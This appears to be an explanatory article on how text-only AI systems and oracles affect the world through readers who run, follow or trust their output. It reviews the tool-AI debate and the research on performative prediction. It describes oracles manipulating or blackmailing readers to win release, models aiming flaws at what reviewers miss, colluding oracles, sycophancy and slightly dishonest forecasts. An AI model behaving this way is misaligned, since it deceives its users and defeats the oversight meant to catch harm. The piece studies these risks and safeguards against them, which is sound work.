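# How AI systems that only produce text can cause harm through the people who act on it

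## How a written answer turns into an event in the world

A text-only AI system only produces writing for people to read. It does not run commands, send messages or operate devices. A rule that limits a system in this way is a text-only restriction. A chatbot without extra tools is a text-only system, and so is what AI safety researchers call an oracle, a system designed only to answer questions. Some of these researchers have long proposed oracles as a safer way to build very capable AI.

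People mostly ask an AI system for text because they mean to use it. They run the code, follow the instructions, file the documents and take the advice. Systems that only produce text are attractive because people are free to ignore what they write, but *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system can still affect the world through its answers.

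### A command copied from a chat window

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a script to extract the totals from a folder of scanned receipts. The reply contains thirty lines of Python and, above them, the command "pip install" followed by the name of a package, which is code that someone else wrote and posted for general use. The person copies the command into a terminal and presses Enter. Pip, the standard Python installer, looks the name up in a public registry called PyPI and downloads whatever it finds under that name, along with any other packages it depends on.

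Some of the downloaded code may run during installation. *Secure installs*, a page of the official documentation for the installer pip, warns that by default pip does not check for remote tampering and that installing involves running arbitrary code from the packages. That code can do anything the user's own account can do, such as reading saved passwords or deleting files. Whether code runs at this stage depends on the packaging. According to Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks*, a ready-built package (a "wheel") only unpacks its files, while a package that comes as source code can run code as it installs, and one source-only package among the dependencies is enough. So a careful user who looks up the package named in the chat can still run code from a dependency that the chat never mentioned.

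Models sometimes tell users to install a hallucinated package, a software library that does not exist, and a stranger can then register its name. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can upload a package, and that neither PyPI, the Python registry, nor npm, its JavaScript equivalent, reviews first-time uploads.

A pip user can add checks by requiring every download to match a recorded fingerprint, or by refusing source packages altogether. For JavaScript packages, npm has gone further by changing its default. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists the install scripts that npm no longer runs automatically and explains how a project can approve or deny them one package at a time. The new default took effect with version 12, whose release GitHub announced that July in *npm install-time security and GAT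 bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This is a real but partial obstacle, because a user who trusted the chatbot about the package may well approve its script too, and the package's code runs anyway once the finished program loads it.

### The chain from text to effect

The receipts case follows a general pattern. A model writes a text, and the person who receives it, the reader, decides whether to act on it. There may also be a review, which is any check by a person or a program after the text is written and before it is used. Both npm's approval step and a colleague's glance over the script count as reviews. Then someone or something executes the text, and an effect follows.

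Restricting an AI system to text affects only the first step in the chain from answer to event. If a coding agent runs an install command itself, the same package runs as when a reader pastes in that command, but no reader decides whether to run it. The restriction therefore adds the reader's decision and a chance to review the command first. If the reader pastes it without looking, the restriction only delays the result by a few seconds.

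### Four carriers

Most text that leads to action is code, a step-by-step procedure, a document or a recommendation. These differ in who acts on them, how soon, and how much anyone can check beforehand.

Once a person starts a program, a computer runs it within seconds and exactly as written, including any mistakes. Code is also the easiest kind of written answer to check, since a reader can go through it line by line, try it on dummy data, or run a scanner on it, but not everyone does. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language, running whatever comes back, and asking again if it fails. About 45% of the professional developers reported always checking the code before use, which is probably an overestimate because they were describing their own diligence. Non-developers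 were the only group in which anyone reported never checking. Users without training tend to judge code by whether it runs, but a script that totals receipts correctly and also sends them to a stranger would pass that test.

When the answer is a procedure, such as how to reset a boiler, wire a thermostat or restore a deleted database, a person carries out the steps over minutes or days. At each step, they may notice that something looks wrong, but they may also misread, skip or improvise. Their errors can therefore make a sound procedure fail or stop a harmful one from working. Before starting, they can compare the steps with a manual or ask someone who has done the job. Once they have started, a mistake may not show until several steps later, when it may be impossible to undo. Requests of this general kind are very common. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages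 Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at around 29% of interactions, the largest single category, although that figure also covers tutoring and general ideas. Practical guidance was still among the leading uses in the 2026 figures in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

Documents usually have two readers. One person asks for the letter, contract or court filing and sends it off, and then a clerk, judge, bank or employer acts on it. The effect can take weeks to arrive, or years if a lease has a faulty clause that doesn't matter until the landlord and tenant have a dispute. Either reader could check much of the document, because the citations, sums and names are on the page, but each may assume the other did. The volume is also large. United Nations University reports that writing makes up 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages, and much of it is editing text the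 user already had.

A recommendation (take the job, refinance the house, wait a week before seeing a doctor) affects the world through the reader's own choice, at once or over months. Recommendations are the hardest answers to check, because often there is no right answer to look up and the person never sees how the other choice would have turned out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one persuaded them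 no more often. People deciding about jobs or houses also lack this feedback, but the 48% figure shouldn't be applied to them, since the questions were puzzles chosen partly because people felt unsure about them.

People also seem more willing to rely on a machine than on a person for such questions, though they don't necessarily act on the answers. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants discussed an upcoming personal decision. They sent more messages treating the other party as an oracle when they believed it was an AI than when they believed it was a human.

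People act on forecasts, as they do on recommendations. A prediction is performative if people's reactions to it change the chance of the event it predicts, as when a forecast that a share will rise leads investors to buy it.

### Error, unwanted aim and misuse

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort the ways AI can do harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm. Because the reader wants the harm, their judgement protects nobody. The remedies instead include refusing requests and restricting access, which makes misuse a separate subject. The other two categories that apply to text-only systems are mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it, and misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

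The corresponding terms for a text are error and unwanted aim. An error is a flaw in an output that serves no aim of the system, such as a garbled package name or two swapped steps in a procedure. An unwanted aim is a model's tendency to produce outputs that serve something other than what its user or developer wants. It need not involve a plot. Sycophancy counts, for example, because the model gives up some accuracy to win the user's approval through agreement or flattery. Shah and colleagues define misalignment just as broadly, and include "instinctive" biases that a model picked up in training.

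A reader generally cannot tell from a single text which of the two is at work, because a wrong dose is the same either way. The difference shows up in where the flaws occur across many texts.

### Counting flawed acts

A simple count makes the difference visible:

flawed acts = outputs × share flawed × share acted on × share of flaws not caught

Each share applies to what the previous one leaves over. Take some invented numbers. A system produces 1,000,000 outputs, 2% of them contain a flaw, people go to act on 60% of those, and review misses half of the flaws:

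1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6,000

At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT handles a million messages about every 35 seconds. The formula doesn't measure how much damage each act does, and most of the 6,000 acts might be as minor as making a spreadsheet with a wrong column heading.

With errors, the share that review catches is fairly stable. Errors land all over the place, including the places where reviewers look, and a review process that has grown up around ordinary mistakes gets good at ordinary mistakes. Now suppose that the flaws come from an unwanted aim, and that the model produces mainly the kind that reviewers miss. Nothing else in the formula needs to change. If review catches only 5% of the flaws, the result is

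1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 11,400

The count less than doubles because the reviewers in the example were poor to begin with. Had they caught 99% of random flaws, the count would have been 120, and the move to 11,400 would be a 95-fold increase. The better reviewers are at catching random flaws, the larger the proportional increase when the flaws stop being random. Adding reviewers also helps less in that case. Two people who each independently catch half of all random flaws leave a quarter of them, or 3,000 acts. If the flaws are ones that both people overlook, the second reviewer adds almost nothing.

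Computer security has distinguished accidental faults from deliberate ones for decades. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, compares designing for a network under an enemy's control to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". It contrasts this with the everyday task of programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Its examples are cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that let computers identify each other. A bug in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a bug in another, which Needham had helped design, for seventeen. If honest mistakes like these can survive that long in a few lines that specialists study, an author who wanted to hide a flaw would have many to choose from.

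The distinction also affects what testing can establish. Shah and colleagues argue that without an adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. The error rate in a fair sample of outputs is a good guide to the rate in the next million, but a much worse one if the flaws appear only in cases unlike the sample. All of this assumes that the model can tell what reviewers will miss and has some tendency to exploit it. Experiments are needed to test both assumptions.

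### Effective action space

A text-only system's effective action space is the set of outcomes it can make likely through its permitted outputs, counting what people do in response. This is a more useful measure of what the system can do than its direct actions, which only change the text on a screen. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point about question-answering systems. Their limited influence on the world was supposed to be a main safety benefit, but that influence may be less limited than it looks because people read the answers.

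*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who does what an advisor directs with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The advisor has no influence at ε = 0 and in effect acts directly, through the person, at ε = 1. In between, a message can shift the probability of any outcome by at most ε in a single step. ε can also change over time. Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later could not find the way alone. The "share acted on" in the count above can drift upward in the same way. The model leaves out readers who treat the advice as evidence and make their own plan, like a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

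Relying on human readers also limits what a text-only system can bring about, and it limits unwanted aims more than errors. An error does damage whenever anyone acts on it, but an aim that requires several particular acts in sequence fails unless people perform every one properly. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success (another invented figure), the whole sequence succeeds about 8% of the time. A system that talks to many people gets many tries, and ten independent tries would raise the chance of at least one success to about 55%, though each failure also leaves a text that somebody could notice.

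Restricting an AI system to text hardly shrinks its effective action space if people accurately carry out nearly everything they read. The reduction is much larger if they ignore, screen out or misapply most of it. The effect could easily differ between an install command and career advice.

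## Arguments about how much a text-only system can bring about

People argued about how much a text-only restriction limits what an AI system can bring about long before such systems had many readers to study. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, for overlooking systems that only display their conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, responded a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Near the end, he admitted he had made little progress on saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

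### An exact version of the question

Take an outcome G, such as a particular package running on a particular laptop, and compare two numbers:

T(G) = the highest probability of G that any permitted text could produce

A(G) = the highest probability of G that any direct action could produce

The works discussed below do not use this notation, which is this reference's own. Restricting a system to text greatly reduces its ability to bring about an outcome G if T(G) is far below A(G), and hardly reduces it if the two are close. The system's effective action space is the set of outcomes G for which T(G) is high.

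How much less likely a text-only system is to bring about an outcome than a system that can act directly depends on the outcome. If a user has asked for an install command and usually pastes whatever comes back, the probability that the command gets run might be 0.9 with a text-only system and 0.99 with one that can run it directly (invented figures). If the outcome is the sale of some shares within a twentieth of a second, the probability may be close to 1 for the system that can act directly, but it is zero for the text-only system because nobody reads that fast.

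An agent that can also write messages has every option that a text-only system has, so T(G) can't exceed A(G) for the same system and the same readers. This is compatible with Stuart Armstrong's view in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (2013) that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs, even though people remain vulnerable to an oracle's traps and social engineering, or may become dependent on it. The condition about the same readers matters because if people check a text-only system less due to its reputation for being harmless, it could end up with more influence than an agent that everyone watches.

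Speed and reliability need a separate comparison. A text might bring about G as surely as a direct action but take a month longer, which gives someone an extra month to step in. T(G) also describes only the best text for a given reader. The same text may affect a thousand people differently, whereas a command runs the same way on a thousand identical machines.

Both numbers are upper bounds, because they cover every text the system could write, including texts it would never write in practice. Its actual effects depend on how it arrives at its answers, and much of the disagreement since 2012 has been about that.

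### The map that leaves the driving to the user

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one for things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, another user's repost of part of the critique). A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another, or ignore the route.

Karnofsky generalised this into a contrast between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. If more data would help, the tool reports what it would collect and why, and a person decides. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software could run this way, and that a very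 capable AI running as a tool would be extraordinarily useful while giving people no reason to expect deliberate trickery.

Karnofsky's proposal requires more than restricting a system to text. His user sees several options with their predicted consequences, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a script usually gets one script and a sentence about what it does. That person can still refuse to use the script, but has no alternatives to compare it with.

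The example also changes when a program has many users. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, pointed out that countless drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic the routes were supposed to avoid. Sending each driver down the road that is fastest for them can even slow everyone down, as in Braess's paradox, where opening a new road lengthens every journey. According to Gwern, people regularly accuse navigation apps of causing this, especially in Los Angeles. So a program without any unwanted aim can rearrange a city's traffic even though every user is free to decline its routes, and that freedom protects drivers from bad routes much better than it protects people living on side streets from the extra traffic.

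Readers' freedom to refuse makes it much harder for a text-only system to bring about outcomes they would recognise as bad. Armstrong, who was mostly sceptical of Karnofsky's proposal, granted this point in *Tools versus agents* (2012). His example was a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, and so on through the population. An agent could start on the plan at once, but it would fail as advice because people would refuse to start or would stop after one or two murders.

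Delay also stops some harmful plans, because it gives people time to notice what is wrong. If a plan takes thirty days and each day there is a 5% chance that somebody does so and halts it, the chance that nobody halts it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. People would not have time to notice and halt a direct action that takes one minute.

Armstrong replied that these filters also affect which plans rank highest. If a system ranks plans by whether they will succeed, it will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. The 5% in the example would be much higher for a series of murders and perhaps close to zero for a faulty clause in a lease. A commenter under Armstrong's post argued more hopefully from the same premise that many terrible plans are ruled out if a plan has to be acceptable to the people who will carry it out. How much this helps depends on how well people can judge a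 plan from its description.

### What a reader can judge from the page

Yudkowsky doubted that people could judge much of what such a system tells them. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. Similarly, an AI system might offer a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen answers like that, the reader is trusting the system without being able to check it.

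Armstrong thought the main difficulty was getting an accurate summary of the system's plan. The most efficient plan for a large goal will read more like "run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this email to that politician" than "cure all diseases" or "kill everyone", so the reader has to rely on the system's own account of where those steps lead. If the system picks the summaries that people will later approve of, a plan that ends with everyone dead or brainwashed might be summarized as "cure all humans". People can't fix this by comparing sample summaries and marking the good ones, because they don't know what the summaries describe. They could train the system on toy problems, but that wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future of humanity. Armstrong concluded that spot checks were the best available safeguard, though a weak one.

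Some commenters objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system. They argued that people who can inspect the reasoning behind a plan don't depend on the summary, and that simpler AI systems could help them monitor more complex ones. This is a good reply for a route planner but a weaker one for today's language models, which produce their answers from billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a chain of reasons. A model can write out its reasoning, but that text comes from the same model, so it isn't an independent check.

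People can often check an answer without understanding where it came from, which is a better reply to both Yudkowsky and Armstrong. Gwern, summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of oracles, notes that some answers are easy to check and that people can verify a random sample of others with more effort. Someone who cannot factor a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Doctors can test a suggested drug in a trial even if no one can explain why it works.

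Machine-checked proof is the extreme case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

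How persuasive the text is has no effect on Lean's checker. If G is "mathematicians accept a false statement as proved", this kind of review brings T(G) close to zero, even if the author is very capable and has an unwanted aim. People still have to read the theorem's statement to check that it expresses the question they meant to ask, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

The check shows that the statement is true, but not that acting on it is safe. A machine-checked proof that some widely used cipher has a fast attack would also pass, and publishing it could expose many bank accounts. The method also doesn't work for most of what people ask chatbots, since nobody has a formal specification of a fair lease or a sensible career move.

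One commenter on *Tools versus agents* had instead suggested making the system safe by keeping it ignorant of the world and its readers. This "Math Oracle" would receive only some axioms and a target statement, return a proof or disproof, and then reset to its initial state. Another commenter replied that such a system could only do abstract mathematics, and that it would become more useful and more dangerous as people gave it knowledge of physics, the Earth and human beings. Claude is a general-purpose model with plenty of such knowledge, so confidence in its proof has to come from checking it.

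### Answers selected for truth and answers selected for effect

Much of the writing on oracles concerns deliberate influence. Karnofsky complained that the 2012 analysis of oracles by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom assumed that an oracle is an agent trapped in a box. Armstrong and O'Rourke, drawing on the same analysis, list what such a system might try: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to its release. They admit that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people. As evidence, they mention informal games in which one person played the oracle, tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. They therefore assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would free it. A design that is safe under those conditions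 should also be safe under easier ones. In the notation above, they set T(escape) to 1.

A truthful answer can also increase the system's influence. Armstrong argued that most plans would work better with the AI overseeing them, so a system that ranks plans by expected success will favour plans that bring people back for more advice. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he again argued that the best plans use the AI, because it is the most effective resource its controller has. A reader who follows such a plan consults the system at every step and gradually becomes dependent on it, which raises ε in Oberman's model of the advice channel.

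Whether a system would produce answers like these depends on how people have trained it to rank them. Suppose someone asks how to build a sturdy bridge, an example from the comments under Armstrong's post. The system could rank each plan by how good the bridge would be if the builders carried it out, or by how likely a good bridge is once the builders have seen the plan. The second ranking rewards attractive descriptions and omitted drawbacks, because these make the builders more likely to go ahead. It amounts to a search for the text that achieves T(G). Karnofsky seems to have meant a ranking like the first, which ignores how people will react, and many of Armstrong's criticisms don't apply to that.

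An oracle scored only on truth does not choose its answers for their effects. If it estimates the probability that a bridge will stand for fifty years, its estimate does not depend on whether the builders will like it. The builders may still act on the answer and do great harm, but the scoring does not reward that harm. T(G) can therefore be high for a dreadful outcome even though the oracle is very unlikely to write the text that would achieve it. This seems to me the strongest argument on Karnofsky's side, and it answers the worry about unwanted aims even where readers are careless.

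The argument that a text-only system has no incentive to influence people holds only if its score doesn't depend on what they do with its answers. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate. If the system were scored on good outcomes instead, it could give false answers that led people to those outcomes. Scoring it on the user's happiness would favour persuading people to take drugs. One proposed way to remove the reward for self-fulfilling predictions is a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

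Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads a more ambitious attempt to build a system that has no goals about the effects of its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The paper proposes training it to explain what people do and say rather than to imitate or please them. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask for predictions about a simulated world in which the system doesn't exist. A second copy could also block an answer, such as an election forecast, that would influence events in ways that violate ethical guidelines.

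*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later turned the proposal into a formal argument. It requires developers never to reward or select a version of the system because of what its released answers caused. Later events can enter a future training set as ordinary observations, but they can't feed back into the current training run. The training data also separate facts from speech. A sentence on a web page goes in as "this author wrote X", and the system has to estimate separately whether X is true. This is meant to discourage it from repeating what people say or telling them what they want to hear.

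Bengio and colleagues then derive an upper limit:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If the possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand (invented figures), the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers expect R to be tiny because the kind of harm they consider would usually take many false reassurances that fit together across many queries. They expect C to be small because no part of the training rewards causing harm. Neither value has been measured, and the step that separates facts from speech has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

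The guarantee covers only unwanted aims. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents people might build on top of the predictor. An honest system can still be wrong about a drug interaction because it lacks data, and its reputation for honesty may lead more people to act on the error. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection in a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

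### Limiting how much an answer can carry

One can also limit the texts a system can send without assuming anything about its aims. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only select from a list of answers known or strongly suspected to be safe. In the extreme case, the only answers are "yes" and "no".

Information theory gives a way to compare such a list with ordinary prose. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice, and n bits distinguish 2^n possibilities. One of 1,000 approved answers therefore carries about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, and a hundred such answers carry about 1,000 bits. A freely written 500-word reply carries roughly 3,000 bits, assuming about one bit per character and six characters per word, including the space. A single chatbot reply of that length has about three times as much room for hidden choices as a hundred answers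 from the list.

A short list lets people review every answer in advance. At a minute each, they could review 1,000 answers in about 17 hours, but they could never review the roughly 2^3000 possible replies of 500 words. The list also puts an exact limit on how much the system can raise the probability of an outcome G by choosing its answer. If an answer drawn at random from the list leads to G with probability p, then no answer on the list can lead to G with a probability above 1,000p, because that answer alone would raise the average above p. So if random answers would bring about some disaster once in a million times, a system that deliberately picks the worst answer would bring it about at most once in a thousand times.

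This protection weakens as answers accumulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the system's reward should depend only on its next answer, since otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. They imagine people who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. These people could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. Each oracle would select from 32 safe messages, but together they would select from 1,024 combinations that nobody has approved. This is fine if people can verify and reward one half of the answer before asking for the other, but if they can't, the two oracles could collude. The list of 1,000 answers has a million ordered pairs, which would take almost two years to review at one minute each without a break.

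A low-bandwidth oracle can still be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a funder give it a list of research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed. The funder then backs the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

However, the bit count limits only how many outcomes a system can select among, not how large they are. The answer to "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" carries at most one bit, but if the operators will follow it, a wrong "yes" could cause a catastrophe. The thousandfold limit doesn't help here either, because even a random answer would cause the restart half the time. A short text can also point to a much longer one, since a one-line install command may name a package that contains a million lines. The safety of an approved list therefore depends heavily on what people have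 arranged to do in response to each answer.

### Whether people would keep the restriction

None of these arguments matters much if people give up the restriction, and Gwern argued that competition would push them to. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. Removing the human becomes more tempting as the software improves. If a model takes five minutes to draft a change to a program and a person takes five minutes to approve it, removing the person doubles the speed. Once the model needs only five seconds, removing the person makes the process 61 times as fast.

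Relying on a person to carry out a system's advice can also make results worse. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters initially chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. A person who copies the program's moves accurately is practically as likely to win as the program would be playing directly, and can only lower those odds by making a mistake. Gwern also reports that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that operational pressure was turning them into rubber stamps.

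Karnofsky had already responded to a version of this objection in 2012, that people racing for power would build agents whatever anyone advised. He argued that such people would ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theories too, so the appropriate response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. This answers the institute, but it does not address the ordinary commercial pressure that Gwern describes, in which each firm removes a slow step without being reckless.

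Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), used the competition argument to support oracles. Byrnes argued that however powerful a safe design is, somebody will be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe one, so people will have to agree on a limit at some point. Byrnes thought oracles were the best place to stop because the rule would be simple: a very capable, general AI may only output pixels to a screen. Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance, whereas a rule allowing "low-impact" agents would lead to endless disputes about how low is low enough. Byrnes also expected that a rogue employee would have a harder time turning an oracle into an unrestrained agent than switching off an existing agent's restraints.

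The rule is relatively easy to audit because it covers only the first step from text to effect, so an auditor who confirms that a system sent no commands still doesn't know how many people pasted commands it wrote into a terminal. Byrnes assumes that the oracle gives honest and non-manipulative answers, so the rule was never meant to guarantee safety on its own. One commenter objected that humans who technically remain in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that companies would defend each upgrade as still being narrow AI. Byrnes conceded that if no coordination of any kind is possible, it hardly matters which kind is easier. He originally marked the post as low confidence, and in 2022 he added that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

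So far, the pressure Gwern described has been stronger than any agreement of the kind Byrnes wanted. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. Introducing an interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin wrote that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents". Bengio has since extended the design and believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that solid in practice or be ready in time. In the agent version, separate code proposes actions and the predictor estimates the harm each would do, so software can block a dangerous action, whereas a text-only system would depend on its reader to reject it.

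## Formal models of predictions that change what they predict

A system rewarded only for accurate forecasts can raise its score by learning more about the world or, if people act on its forecasts, by issuing ones that make the world easier to predict. It can do the second without a hidden plan, as long as its score depends on events and readers respond to its forecasts.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, since publishing one can make it false. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used a theorem from topology to prove that a forecast can influence events and still be accurate. Machine-learning researchers now call the study of forecasts that influence what they predict "performative prediction". According to *Dissecting Performative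 Prediction* (2026), the name comes from "performative utterance", a philosophers' term for a sentence like "I promise", which makes a promise instead of describing one.

### A forecast about a bank

Suppose a widely trusted AI system announces a probability p that a certain bank will fail this month. Depositors read the forecast, and the more alarming it is, the more of them withdraw their money. The true probability of failure then depends on the announcement (the function is invented):

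f(p) = 0.02 + 0.96(3p² − 2p³)

The bank has a 2% chance of failing if the system announces 0%, and a 98% chance if it announces 100%. Depositors barely react to differences between small risks but react strongly to differences around 50%.

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. This bank has three fixed points, at 0.5 and at the solutions of p² − p + 1/48 = 0, which are about 0.021 and 0.979. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) also uses a bank run as an example. It treats fixed points as the standard of honesty, because a forecaster who announces one still believes it after taking the announcement's effects into account.

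A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects the best score from reporting its true belief. Squared error is one such rule. The loss is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. If the true probability of failure is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p = q. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50%. A forecaster with no influence on the event can only reduce the first part. In the bank example, q is f(p), so the forecaster can also reduce the second part.

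| Announced chance of failure | True chance after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.0199 |
| 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0208 |
| 30% | 22.7% | 0.181 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 77.3% | 0.181 |
| 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.0208 |
| 99.5% | 98.0% | 0.0199 |

The forecasts of 2.1% and 97.9% are both honest and have the same expected loss, although the bank will probably survive the first and almost certainly won't survive the second. The score measures only accuracy, so it doesn't favour the forecast that the bank is likely to survive. The problem gets worse if 0.96 becomes 0.98, because a forecast of 100% then guarantees that the bank fails and so has a loss of exactly zero, which no other forecast can beat.

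The best-scoring forecast is also slightly false. Announcing 0.5% instead of 2.1% calms a few depositors and lowers the true chance of failure from 2.13% to 2.01%. The misstatement adds about 0.0002 to the loss, but the more predictable outcome reduces it by about 0.0012. Announcing 99.5% scores equally well. An insurer that trusted the 0.5% figure would charge about a quarter of what it needed to cover its losses.

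### Why honest forecasts rarely score best

The bank example illustrates a general problem. Near a fixed point, a small change in the forecast adds almost nothing to the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, but it changes how predictable the event is. In the two-outcome case, the loss at a fixed point changes at the rate (1 − 2p)f′(p), where f′(p) is how strongly the true probability responds to the forecast. This rate is zero only if the forecast is exactly 50% or readers don't respond to small changes in it. At any other fixed point, the forecaster can improve its score by moving its forecast slightly away from the honest answer.

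Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. A rule is strictly proper if any false report scores worse than the true one when forecasts have no influence. If the readers' reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that a best-scoring forecast is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts that call some outcome impossible. They also proved that, under every strictly proper rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than the honest one even when there is only one honest forecast and readers dampen its influence.

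The best-scoring forecast is only slightly dishonest if readers react weakly. Under squared error with two outcomes, the gap between that forecast and the truth is at most the steepness of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. At 0.5% the steepness is about 0.03 and the distance is 0.495, which gives the gap of 1.5 percentage points in the table. If raising the forecast by one point never moved the true probability by more than a fifth of a point, the gap couldn't exceed 10 points. How much an accuracy score rewards false forecasts therefore depends on how many people act on them. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reaction functions, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the truth.

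If there are two outcomes and a known limit on how steep f can be, people can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like. However, the rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, like paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds but a few cents near one-half. It also favours either the highest or the lowest of the honest forecasts, so the predictor still has an incentive to choose between a healthy bank and a failed one. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap.

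### How training affects the forecast

These results assume that the system picks whichever forecast has the best expected score, counting the forecast's own effects, and that it knows how readers will react. Training doesn't necessarily produce a system like that.

A simpler system announces a forecast, observes how often banks like this one fail afterwards, and announces that frequency next time. It never compares the effects of different announcements. If it starts at 40%, its next forecasts are about 36%, 30%, 23%, 15%, 8% and 4%, and it settles at 2.1%. If it starts at 60%, it climbs to 97.9%. In both cases the system honestly reports the frequency it observed and pursues no aim, but its starting guess determines whether the bank is likely to survive. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* argues more generally that one can always efficiently find predictors that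 shape outcomes and pass rigorous tests of accuracy, but that the results are not always desirable.

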